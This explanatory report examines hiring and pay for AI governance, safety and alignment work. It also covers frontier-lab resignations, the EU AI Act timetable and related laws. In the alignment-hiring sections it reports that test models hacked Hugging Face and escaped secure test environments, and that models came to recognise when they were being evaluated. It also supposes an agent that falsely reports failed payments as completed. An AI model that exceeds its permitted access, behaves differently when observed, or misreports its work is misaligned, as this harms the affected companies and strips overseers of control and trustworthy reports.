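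| Building postings | 7 | 10.85 |
| Builders per governance posting | 7 | 5.7 |
| Difference | 6 | 8.9 |

The ratio of building postings to governance postings falls, but the difference between them grows by almost half. For every governance posting at the start of the year, building postings rise by 3.85 and governance postings by only 0.91. To stop the difference from widening, governance postings would have to grow by 385% in a year, seven times as fast as building postings.

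If both rates continued, the difference would keep widening for the first seven years, and governance postings would catch up after a little over nine. By then there would be more than 400 times as many of them as at the start. No labour market grows that fast, so the rates can't last long enough for governance to catch up this way.

The result depends heavily on the growth rates used. With the 36% growth that Ladders found in well-paid AI ethics postings, the ratio would worsen to about 1 to 8. With 91% for governance and less than 13% for builders, the difference would shrink. That could happen, because the 55% covers every posting that lists an AI skill, and demand for builders alone may be growing more slowly.

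In Lightcast's data on US job postings, machine learning skills are requested far more often than AI ethics or governance skills, but the ratio is shrinking. In 2024, 0.92% of postings asked for machine learning and 0.02% for AI ethics or governance, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). A year later the shares were 0.99% and 0.05%. Machine learning went from being requested 46 times as often to about 20 times as often, while the difference between the two shares grew slightly, from 0.90 to 0.94 percentage points.

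These figures are imprecise. Because of rounding, the governance share could have grown by anything from about 80% to about 270%. Lightcast also added 24 skills to its list for the 2026 report, according to Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and revised older figures. For example, the AI share of information-sector postings in 2024 is 9.3% in the 2025 edition but 7.8% in the 2026 edition. The governance share probably did rise, since a revision of that size would not cancel the increase.

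### Pay

The best-known figures for governance pay come from IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (2025), which is based on a survey of more than 1,600 people in over 60 countries in March and April 2025. In the technology sector, the median salary was $205,000 for legal and compliance staff and $221,000 for technical AI governance staff. The usual figure for builders comes from LinkedIn, which reported in August 2026 that the typical US posting for an AI job lists about $177,000, compared with $80,000 for other jobs.

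| Job | Pay | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI governance, technology sector | $221,000 | Median from survey | IAPP |
| Legal and compliance, technology sector | $205,000 | Median from survey | IAPP |
| AI governance only, all sectors | $151,800 | Median from survey | IAPP |
| All AI jobs | $177,000 | Typical advertised pay | LinkedIn |
| AI engineer | $166,000 | Median | LinkedIn |
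| Forward deployed engineer | $199,000 | Median | LinkedIn |
| Head of AI | $236,000 | Median | LinkedIn |
| Misuse analyst at Anthropic | Mid to upper $200,000s | Advertised range | Axios |
| Researcher in biological and chemical risks at OpenAI | $295,000 to $445,000 | Advertised range, base salary | Axios |
| Alignment researcher at Anthropic | $350,000 to $500,000 | Advertised range | Anthropic |

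Royle (2026), in *Millennials are winning the AI talent wars*, gives the LinkedIn medians for individual jobs.

For several reasons, the table can't establish that governance work pays better than building AI systems, or that safety work at frontier developers pays best, although its figures seem to suggest both.

- **Seniority.** IAPP asked people what they earn in their present jobs, and many of them have long careers behind them. Job postings cover vacancies, including many for beginners. Royle writes that Gen Z workers make up more than two-thirds of new hires for AI engineers and forward deployed engineers.
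- **Sector.** IAPP's $205,000 and $221,000 are its highest medians, and both are for technology companies. LinkedIn's $177,000 covers all sectors. People in IAPP's survey who worked only on AI governance had a median of $151,800 across all sectors, which is below LinkedIn's figure.
- **Place and date.** LinkedIn's figure is for the US, where pay is high, while IAPP's respondents were spread around the world and answered more than a year earlier. This probably makes governance pay look lower than it would in an American sample.
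- **The mix of jobs.** LinkedIn's AI category includes data annotators, whose median is $51,000 according to Axios. Without them, the median for AI jobs would be higher.
- **Who answers.** At least 77% of IAPP's respondents held one of its certificates, and certificate holders generally earned more. They may not represent governance staff as a whole.

The $445,000 that OpenAI advertises is the most it expects to pay in base salary for one particular job, and most people it hires will presumably get less. IAPP's median is the midpoint for a much broader group, half of whom earn more, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

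Base salary also leaves out much of what frontier developers pay. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that technical workers at top AI companies can easily earn seven-figure packages. Much of that is usually company shares, which the advertised ranges don't include. IAPP's definition of base salary excludes bonuses, which almost seven in ten of its respondents received.

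None of these sources compares a safety job with a building job at the same employer, in the same place and at the same level. The closest comparison for governance is within IAPP's technology sector, where technical staff earned $16,000, or about 8%, more than legal and compliance staff. Both figures come from the same survey, but neither group is made up of people who build AI systems. LinkedIn's medians use the same country and method, and they show how much pay varies with seniority. A director of AI earns around $300,000, according to Fortune (2026), almost twice as much as an AI engineer.

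The employer can affect pay even more. Transformer reports that the EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, advertised salaries between $55,000 and $120,000. OpenAI's minimum salary for its risk researcher is about two and a half times the AI Office's maximum, although EU staff pay very little tax.

For frontier developers, the nearest benchmark is "member of technical staff", a title that AI laboratories often give to researchers and engineers. LinkedIn's median pay for the title is roughly $245,000, and OpenAI's risk researcher and Anthropic's alignment researchers would start well above that. This suggests that frontier developers pay their safety researchers as highly skilled technical staff. It doesn't prove that safety researchers earn more than the colleagues who build the models, because LinkedIn's figure also covers smaller companies. A proper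 test would compare the full packages for a safety role and a model-building role advertised by the same developer, in the same city and at the same level of experience.

### Do the two kinds of demand compete?

In national figures, demand for builders and demand for governance staff tend to rise together. Both grew in the US in 2025. In 2023, when AI development postings fell, the growth of ethics and governance skills in Wiese and colleagues' leading industries had also stalled.

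This is to be expected, because each new AI system gives a company more to test, document and monitor. A bank that deploys an agent to handle customers' payments needs someone to limit what the agent can do and someone to check that the limits work. If the bank cancels the project, it no longer needs people for those tasks. The extra governance work may arrive later than the building work, and some of it will go to existing staff, so the two numbers won't necessarily change at the same time or rate. The large differences between countries in Axipro's data also suggest there is no fixed ratio between them.

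Many jobs combine building AI systems with safety work. Kory Kantenga, an economist at LinkedIn, told CBS News that AI engineers must be able to evaluate their models and update them based on the results. That is partly safety engineering, but a count of governance jobs would not include it. If engineers do more of the testing themselves, a company could take more care over its AI without advertising any safety jobs.

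Lightcast's data seem to show employers asking AI builders for more of these skills, but the evidence is ambiguous. Magrini (2026), writing for Lightcast in *Emerging skills in AI jobs*, found that demand for "trustworthiness" in AI postings had risen by over 6,000% since early 2022. The median advertised salary for those jobs rose from $84,400 in 2022 to $181,100 in 2025, which Magrini takes as a sign that employers will pay a premium for the skill. But an employer who lists the word may want either a trustworthy employee or someone who can make AI trustworthy. The low 2022 salary would fit ordinary jobs that asked for honest workers, and the later rise may mean that the word now appears in postings for different jobs. The 6,000% increase must also have started from a very small number of postings.

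Safety teams and product teams compete most directly for technical people. An engineer who can train a large model can also train a model to detect misuse, so a safety team has to match what product teams offer. There is much less competition for lawyers and compliance managers, because few of them would become machine learning engineers. Hiring Lab found that in the US the share of AI postings that mention responsible AI is highest in law, research and development, banking and finance, and education. Postings for technology jobs tend to ask for AI skills in general.

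Competition for budget within a company is harder to see. A chief technology officer with a budget for ten people may well hire ten engineers and leave governance to the privacy team. National totals can rise for both groups even while thousands of firms do this.

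## How much of the hiring is for alignment research?

Alignment research makes up a very small part of the hiring. The 80,000 Hours job board listed fewer than 400 technical research vacancies a year between 2023 and 2026, from employers of every kind. By comparison, US employers alone posted roughly 19,000 vacancies in 2025 that listed skills in AI ethics or governance. Perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 people worldwide do alignment research for a living, and nearly all of those at large companies work for frontier developers.

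### How many people do it

The most detailed public count, from September 2025, is about 620 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 489 in policy, governance and advocacy. The person who made it used web searches and an AI research tool to list 70 technical organisations and 45 others, then estimated the number of safety staff from their websites. The same person's 2022 count was about 300 in technical work and 100 in non-technical work. A curve fitted to the technical figures from 2010 to 2025 rises by 21% a year.

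About one in seven of the 620 worked at a frontier developer:

| Developer | Technical safety staff | Policy and governance staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | Not on the list |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 |
| Meta | 5 | Not on the list |

These company figures are outside guesses and are probably much too low. Anthropic advertised about 99 research jobs on the 80,000 Hours board in the three years to March 2026. Some of those adverts were probably repeats or for policy research, and some of the people hired have probably left. Even so, a company with 40 technical safety staff is unlikely to have needed to advertise so many jobs.

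The rest of the list has errors in both directions. It gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 people, but a member of the center thought the true number was about 18. It also leaves out several Chinese institutes, and academics who work on safety but describe themselves as, for example, language model researchers. Other errors make the total too high. Apart Research appears twice, with 10 people and again with 40, and some of the 620 don't do alignment research even on a generous definition. The list includes Epoch AI, which forecasts AI progress; SERI MATS, which trains researchers; and several security firms.

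80,000 Hours has a much larger estimate. According to the wiki page *Safety Research & Resources*, it thinks "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, including researchers at the big developers and in universities. This figure is second-hand, and it covers more than alignment research, since work on major risks includes policy and preventing misuse.

The estimate of 1,000 to 2,000 alignment researchers is an adjustment of the September 2025 count. If the 620 people counted then grew by 21% a year, there would be nearly 800 by the end of 2026. Adding a few hundred for researchers the count missed at frontier developers, and more for universities and Chinese institutes, could bring the total close to 2,000. These additions are guesses, so the true number could lie outside the range, but it is very unlikely to be as high as 12,500, the UK government's estimate for AI assurance in Britain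 alone.

### What the developers say about their own staff

Anthropic told Axios that it had "hundreds" of safety staff. The company had about 5,300 employees on 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which cites the registration filing for its stock market listing. "Hundreds" could mean anything from 200 to 900 people, or between 4% and 17% of the staff. The figure seems to include misuse staff, so the share who do alignment research must be lower.

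OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't seem to have published a comparable number. OpenAI's would now be harder to work out because it has merged safety and research under one vice-president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Outsiders can't always tell whether a team still exists. In August 2026, OpenAI disputed a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

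394 OpenAI employees and many from other developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 petition calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. People in any job could sign it, so the 394 is not a count of OpenAI's safety staff.

### What alignment staff do, and what else developers advertise

The best recent description of alignment jobs at OpenAI comes from three people who lost theirs. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, describe their work before OpenAI fired them in October 2026:

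- Tomek Korbak studied whether people can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before answering. He helped to find out why this had become harder with OpenAI's Astra models.
- Jasmine Wang co-led the programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.
- Mikita Balesni tested models for misalignment. Before joining OpenAI he was among the first to notice that models were starting to recognise when someone was evaluating them.

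Korbak and Balesni also helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. So a job in alignment research can involve a lot of evaluation and some investigation of incidents.

Some alignment jobs need little programming. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes moving from a grant-making foundation, where he had led a team studying the big questions about AI's future, to a job helping to design Claude's character and the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Other researchers work on interpretability, studying the calculations inside a model to learn why it behaves as it does. In the 2025 count, interpretability was among the three largest categories of technical safety work and included Anthropic's 40 people.

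Developers also advertise for people who know about weapons. *What Can The Disaster-Focused Roles AI Companies Are Hiring For Tell Us* (Ascott, 2026) lists two job titles from May 2026, "Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives" at Anthropic and "Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks" at OpenAI. Anthropic told Axios that it puts the exact harm in the title to attract the right candidates, and that its safety analysts must be able to think like someone trying to evade detection.

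Specialists in weapons and explosives get much of the press coverage of "AI safety hiring", but they are mainly concerned with what people might do with a model, while alignment researchers are mainly concerned with what the model might do that nobody asked for. The work overlaps when an explosives specialist helps train a model to refuse dangerous requests. But a developer that doubled its team of weapons analysts would have more safety staff and possibly no more alignment researchers.

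### Security jobs outnumber research jobs

The 80,000 Hours job board shows more fully what developers want. It carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security from 540 organisations between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026. The board's staff tag each posting with one or more of the main skills it needs, so the shares total more than 100%. Across the whole board, 43% of postings had the research tag, 24% policy, 21% software engineering and 19% information security.

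An analysis of the tags by type of employer gives these results:

| Employer | Postings | Need research skills | Most common other skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 645 | 37% | Information security, 49% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | 47% | Policy, 30% |
| Governments and public bodies | 386 | 48% | Policy, 55% |
| Universities | 229 | 86% | Policy, 22% |

The remaining 1,954 postings came from employers outside these four groups, many of them small companies. The developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek.

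Information security was the most common skill in the developers' postings, ahead of software engineering at 39%. The developers posted 18% of the jobs on the board, but 46% of those that needed information security. Only 8% of their postings needed both research and security skills, so research and security are mostly separate jobs. One reason for the demand is that anyone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Security staff protect against such theft, but they don't improve the model's behavior.

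The analysis counted jobs from all of Google, including one for a product manager in AI security, which might have inflated the security share. But Anthropic alone had almost the same split, with 46% for security and 39% for research. A more serious limitation is that the board's staff choose which jobs to list. If they came to value security more, its share on the board would rise even if the companies' hiring stayed the same.

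The figure of fewer than 400 technical research jobs a year comes from the same tags. Over the three years, 1,571 postings needed research skills, and 414 of those also needed policy skills. That leaves 1,157, or about 386 a year, equal to 2% of the 19,000 US vacancies for AI ethics and governance skills. The six developers posted 239 research jobs, or about 80 a year, equal to 0.4% of the 19,000, and some of those jobs will have been for policy research too.

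Both percentages are rough, because the job board covers the whole world while the 19,000 figure covers only the US. The board also misses jobs that employers fill privately, and one advert can lead to several hires. Even if the developers had advertised four times as many research jobs as the board shows, the number would be less than 2% of the governance vacancies.

Of 349 leadership posts on the board, at organisations of all kinds, 52% required management skills and under 9% required research skills. Many of these employers do policy work or advocacy, so these figures may not apply to jobs running an alignment team.

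### Do banks, insurers and hospitals hire alignment researchers?

There is no good evidence that banks, insurers, hospitals or retailers advertise jobs in alignment research. None of them appears among the 70 technical organisations in the 2025 count, but this is weak evidence because the person who compiled it was looking for organisations known for AI safety. A large bank with its own AI research group may well employ someone who studies how to explain a model's decisions, which partly overlaps with alignment research. But such jobs must be rare, and they probably have other titles.

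The jobs at these firms that are closest to alignment research are in assurance and safety engineering. Banks, for example, employ model validators, who check whether a credit model predicts defaults accurately, whether it will keep doing so in a recession and whether its documentation is complete. An alignment researcher is more likely to ask whether a language model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it. The closest example in retail is an AI governance job at Walmart Canada that favoured candidates with red-team experience, which frontier developers also want.

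Deployers have a commercial reason to leave alignment research to others. An insurer that found a better way to train models to be honest could rarely use it, because it buys its models and usually can't retrain them. If it passed the method to the developer, the developer and all its other customers, including rival insurers, would benefit as much as the insurer did. A deployer that trains or heavily adapts its own models has more to gain, but changing supplier would usually still be cheaper than hiring a research team.

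### Does governance hiring count as alignment demand?

If a bank hires ten people to govern its AI, it is unclear whether demand for alignment expertise has risen. Some people regard corporate AI governance as a separate profession from alignment research, one that does little about misaligned models. Others expect that as companies begin to use AI agents, the two fields will need the same skills.

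Job postings offer evidence that corporate AI governance and alignment research are separate professions. None of Walmart's requirements for its senior compliance manager, for example, would help someone find out whether a model is deceiving its developer. Legal skills, which are central to corporate governance, appeared in only 1.2% of the postings on the 80,000 Hours board.

The incidents of 2026 are stronger evidence. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that models Anthropic and OpenAI were testing internally took unauthorised actions, including the attack on Hugging Face. Some of these models broke out of secure test environments and into other companies' systems. A compliance officer at a bank that planned to buy the finished product could not have prevented this, even with perfect records.

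Alignment is also an unsolved research problem. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that there is not yet a reliable way to align AI systems and that current techniques can only "nudge AIs towards better behavior". A customer's approval process can't align them either. A governance team can refuse to buy a model or limit what it can access, which may matter a great deal to the firm but doesn't change the model itself.

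The case for convergence rests on agents. A person usually reads a chatbot's wrong answer before anything happens, but an agent that can make payments may act before anyone reviews its output. If the agent fails to complete a step in a payment run but reports that everything went through, the firm's own staff need to know how often it hides failures and whether it does so more often when nobody checks. These are questions about misalignment, and staff in the firm's risk or audit department have to answer them.

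Anthropic warned investors in its registration filing that it is unclear when an agent's actions could legally bind the organisation using it, and that human reviewers may be unable to keep up (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). Franzen adds that the company wants Claude to become millions of autonomous collaborators that work on assignments for weeks. A firm that relied on such agents could hardly have a person read everything they did, so it would need automatic monitoring of the sort developers build.

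But companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in a filing, so the warning doesn't show that deployers are hiring people to deal with it. Ascott also predicts that oversight jobs will spread from AI developers to other employers, but offers no data.

There is better evidence at the developers that alignment work and AI assurance are converging. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The rules cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, dispute resolution, secure on-site workspace and the terms on which assessors may publish, and would look familiar to a financial auditor.

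All four assessors come from the alignment side, though. Each was on the 2025 list of technical safety organisations, and together they had only about 94 staff, roughly the same number as listed for the four frontier developers. Here, alignment specialists have adopted auditors' methods. There is no comparable example of auditors or compliance staff learning to do alignment research, and there are no figures on how many people move between a bank's risk department and a frontier developer.

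If every model did exactly what its developer intended, a privacy lawyer would still have nearly as much work, because such a model can process data unlawfully, while an alignment researcher would have almost none. Someone who tests agents at a bank would still check for bad instructions and excessive permissions, but no longer for deception.

On that test, most governance hiring isn't demand for alignment expertise, and published totals for "AI governance jobs" don't show that more people are working on misaligned models. Convergence is more plausible in the part of assurance and safety engineering that deals with agents. That part could grow quickly, since nearly 90,000 US postings listed agentic AI skills in 2025. Adverts from banks or insurers that ask for experience in testing whether agents deceive their users would be a useful sign of convergence, but even a large number of postings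 for ordinary compliance skills would not settle the question.

### Should people who care about safety work at frontier developers?

Most corporate alignment jobs are at the companies building the systems that alignment researchers worry about. During a public argument about this in autumn 2026, several employees resigned and one of the field's best-known scientists asked others to do the same.

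Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years in model-building roles, researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. In his view, staff at OpenAI haven't fully taken in what is at stake, while those at Anthropic understand it but are caught in a race because they believe no rival would be as careful and so they had better get there first. Public attention to AI risk surged after his post, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, and the heads of several frontier developers then called for a slowdown.

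Two safety leaders who remain at Anthropic replied in public and largely agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and isn't clearly on track to get one. Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. He thinks companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

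Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about a week before Coxon's post. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier developer to spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He was staying in the field, as he was about to join METR, which evaluates AI companies' systems from outside.

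David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned at the start of October. He wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but argued that this no longer works as AI becomes more capable (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wants AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where slow planning and layers of backup keep a single mistake from causing a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. If OpenAI took his advice, it would need experienced safety engineers from other industries as well as more alignment researchers.

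OpenAI replied that it is tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving the live monitoring of its models. It also said it is making sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. Executives at both companies have argued more generally that safety and capability don't conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. Nolan points out, however, that the consequences can be worse when a more powerful model does go wrong.

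The appeal to leave came on 8 October from Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI. Bengio (2026), in *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, addresses the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work. He argues as follows:

1. No country or company is ready to build the most capable AI safely, and regulation probably won't arrive in time.
2. Safety work inside the companies doesn't slow the race enough. It sometimes conflicts with their main goal, which is to make the next model easier to release.
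3. Safety-minded staff therefore lend their skills to a dangerous project, and could do more good elsewhere.

Bengio accepts that those who stay have "real reasons to continue", above all because staff have much more information and many more resources than the public. But he suspects that some have stopped believing they have a choice, and quotes Coxon's description of "almost resignation" among former colleagues. Bengio has a stake in the question because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design and that he writes lacks time and people. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work.

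Korbak, Wang and Balesni are the best example of what insiders can do. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and he worked on a fault in models that few outsiders could have examined. But in their letter, they write that OpenAI fired them for conduct that had been normal a month earlier, and that colleagues are now afraid to speak. They deny leaking information to the press. This is their side of a dispute with a former employer, but even if OpenAI had good reasons, the episode shows that insiders keep their access only as long as the company wants them there.

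Hubinger and Marks accept most of what Coxon said about the danger, and Bengio accepts that insiders have advantages. The two camps disagree about whether one more safety researcher at a frontier developer makes its models safer or mainly helps it release them sooner. The answer could easily differ by job. Someone who investigates incidents and shares the findings with METR has a better case for staying than someone whose work mostly removes obstacles to a launch.

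The dispute has probably had little effect on the number of jobs so far. Coxon, Benton and Robinson are only three people, and Anthropic alone says it has hundreds of safety staff. Companies usually want to replace researchers who leave, so a wave of resignations would at first increase job postings even as the number of people doing the work fell. Postings would then be a misleading measure of how much alignment research gets done. LawZero had about 10 staff in September 2025 and METR about 31, so such organisations would need time to absorb hundreds of departing researchers, even with new funding.

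## How do legal duties turn into jobs?

Laws on AI rarely create jobs directly. A law imposes a duty, the company breaks the duty into tasks, and a manager decides who will do them, often choosing people who already work there. The EU AI Act doesn't require companies to appoint an AI officer. Its duties for high-risk systems will apply only from December 2027, though some companies have probably already hired people to prepare for them.

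### From a duty to a vacancy

Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants. The Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use, so the employer will have duties as a deployer. Those duties could turn into work as follows.

1. Someone decides whether the high-risk rules cover the software. An article from the IAPP warns that most teams have an opinion about this but few have a written, approved decision. A chatbot that answers general questions from staff is a very different case from a system that ranks applicants.
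2. Someone turns each duty into tasks. The Act requires human overseers with competence, training, authority and support. The employer therefore has to choose recruiters for this, train them and give them the power to overrule the ranking. The IAPP article observes that companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.
3. A manager gives the tasks to existing staff, a new employee or an outside firm.
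4. Someone checks that the recruiters really do overrule the software when it is wrong, and keeps evidence of the checks.

If 40 recruiters each spend two hours a week reviewing rankings, the total is 80 hours, or about two full-time jobs. This work creates no vacancy because existing recruiters do it. The employer might advertise one new job to write the procedure, train the recruiters and check a sample of their decisions, or it might pay a consultant to do this. Job postings would then show at most one job for roughly three jobs' worth of work.

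### What the AI Act requires for high-risk systems

Most of the duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The table draws on *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, and on the European Commission's *Article 26* for deployers. Under the Act, companies decide how to staff these duties, so the last column is an inference from how companies divide similar work in product safety and privacy.

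| Duty | Main tasks | Who usually does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify possible harms to health, safety and rights, reduce them, and repeat this as the system changes | Product risk manager, with engineers |
| Data governance | Record where data came from, look for gaps and bias, and correct them | Data scientists, with a privacy lawyer |
| Technical documentation | Write a file that shows how the system meets each requirement, and keep it up to date | Engineers, with compliance staff |
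| Human oversight | Design the system so that a person can understand, override and stop it | Designers and engineers |
| Quality management | Write procedures for design, testing, incidents and records, and set out who is responsible for each | Quality or compliance manager |
| Conformity assessment | Check the system against the requirements before it goes on the market | Compliance staff or an outside body |
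| Deployers' duties | Assign overseers, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform workers and the people it helps to make decisions about | The department that uses the system, with HR, IT and compliance |

Most of the content in technical documentation has to come from engineers. If nobody recorded the origin of the training data, a compliance officer can't easily reconstruct it two years later, so providers have reason to start this work long before the legal deadline. They must also keep the file for ten years after the system goes on the market, which means somebody has to look after it long after the original team has moved on.

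High-risk systems must also be accurate and hard to attack. The Act mentions poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. Testing for these is safety engineering and requires skills similar to a red team's. None of the duties in the table requires alignment research. The closest duties are in separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers must evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. Those rules cover only a handful of companies.

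Much of the new assurance work will stay inside companies rather than go to outside auditors. For most of the uses on the Act's list, including recruitment and credit scoring, the provider does the "conformity assessment" itself by checking its own system and signing a declaration. Outside inspection is more common for AI in products that already need it, such as many medical devices. The inspector is then a "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has approved to check products.

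Other duties are easy to outsource. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, who verifies the paperwork, keeps copies for ten years and deals with the authorities. An American software company with no European office will probably buy this as a service, and one representative can serve many clients.

The Act rarely specifies how many people a company needs. One exception is that when a system identifies someone from their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can waive this for uses such as policing and border control. The Act also requires national authorities to have "a sufficient number of personnel permanently available" with expertise in AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights, so regulators will be looking for many of the same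 people as companies.

A decision that seems purely commercial can also add to a company's legal duties. If a lender uses a general-purpose chatbot to score loan applications, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot's developer must give the lender information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. Someone at the lender needs to check for such a restriction before the project starts, which is a good reason to involve a lawyer or AI governance manager in purchasing.

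Some companies will need fewer new procedures than the table suggests. Banks, for example, can meet most of the quality management duty by following the governance rules they already have under financial law.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the Act. According to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards and national arrangements for assessing systems were running late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

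The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except the last, which comes from Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI, and the duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, and enforcement of the rules already in application |
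| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for older systems that must mark their output as AI-generated |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products covered by Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems already in use that are intended for public authorities |

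The delay is 16 months for the uses in Annex III and a year for products. Orrick explains that an Annex III system on the market before December 2027 will have to comply only if the provider substantially modifies it afterwards. This gives providers a reason to release systems early. It also creates the new task of judging whether each later update is a substantial modification.

The Omnibus also softened a duty that already applied. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough for their work, but now they must "take measures to support" that understanding. A training department can meet either version, but the earlier one could create more work because it gave companies more reason to test their staff and keep the results.

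### AI laws in US states

The US has no comparable federal law, but several states have passed laws on AI.

The most important law for frontier developers is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act adds similar duties from January 2027, though the two laws affect few employers. A developer needs people to write and update the published framework, run the tests it has committed to and decide quickly whether an incident is reportable. This work is mostly governance and safety engineering, with some alignment research where the tests concern misaligned models.

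State laws for deployers are narrower than the EU's. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants, and required them to disclose when they use AI in decisions such as hiring. Texas bans some intentional misuses of AI. Colorado passed a much broader law on high-risk systems in 2024, but legislators postponed it before its duties applied. A company that operates in many states may need a lawyer just to keep track of these laws, even if none requires much on its own.

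### Standards, contracts and procurement

A company may also need AI governance staff because customers ask for evidence that its AI is under control. Two voluntary documents often shape these requests.

The AI Risk Management Framework comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published it in 2023. It groups the work under four headings:

- Govern: set policies and responsibilities.
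- Map: work out what the system is for and whom it could affect.
- Measure: test and track the risks.
- Manage: decide which risks to deal with first, and respond to them.

NIST doesn't certify companies against the framework. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, covers similar topics but allows certification. It requires an AI management system that includes a policy, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and regular reviews by senior managers. An outside certification body checks whether the company meets these requirements.

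For example, a hospital buying scheduling software might ask bidders for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, although no law requires one. A small software company that wants the contract then needs someone to write the policies and run the assessments, someone else to do the internal audit, and a certification body to do the external audit. The hospital needs someone in procurement who can tell whether the certificate covers the product it is buying or only another part of the supplier's business.

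Laws can strengthen this effect. In Texas, companies that follow the voluntary NIST framework or a similar one may have a defence in court. The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its models, tools and components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. A supplier that sells nothing high-risk may still have to produce test results and documents for a customer. Free and open-source components are exempt, apart from general-purpose models.

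An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't prove compliance with the Act. The EU is preparing its own standards for showing compliance. Data Protection Report (2026), a law blog, explains that once the Official Journal lists a standard, a provider that follows it will have a "presumption of conformity". This means regulators will start by assuming that the provider meets the duties the standard covers. The choice of standard will probably affect which skills employers ask for, because a company that can follow a detailed checklist needs fewer people to interpret the law.

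There is little direct evidence on how many jobs these contracts create. The closest figures come from a 2026 cybersecurity survey on where professional certificates matter most. Client requirements came up in 37% of answers, auditing in 33% and insurance plans in 17%. These certificates are for people, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 certifies organisations, but the figures at least suggest that customers can matter as much as auditors.

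### The data protection officer as precedent

Since May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required public authorities, and companies that monitor people or handle sensitive data on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer. The officer advises the organisation, monitors compliance and deals with the regulator.

In 2016, Heimes and Pfeifle projected roughly 75,000 of these posts worldwide. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (Yener, Hassan and Bashir, 2026) compares this projection with its own figure of about 500,000 privacy professionals in Europe within a year of the GDPR taking effect. The comparison makes it look as though the law created nearly seven times as many jobs as expected, in Europe alone.

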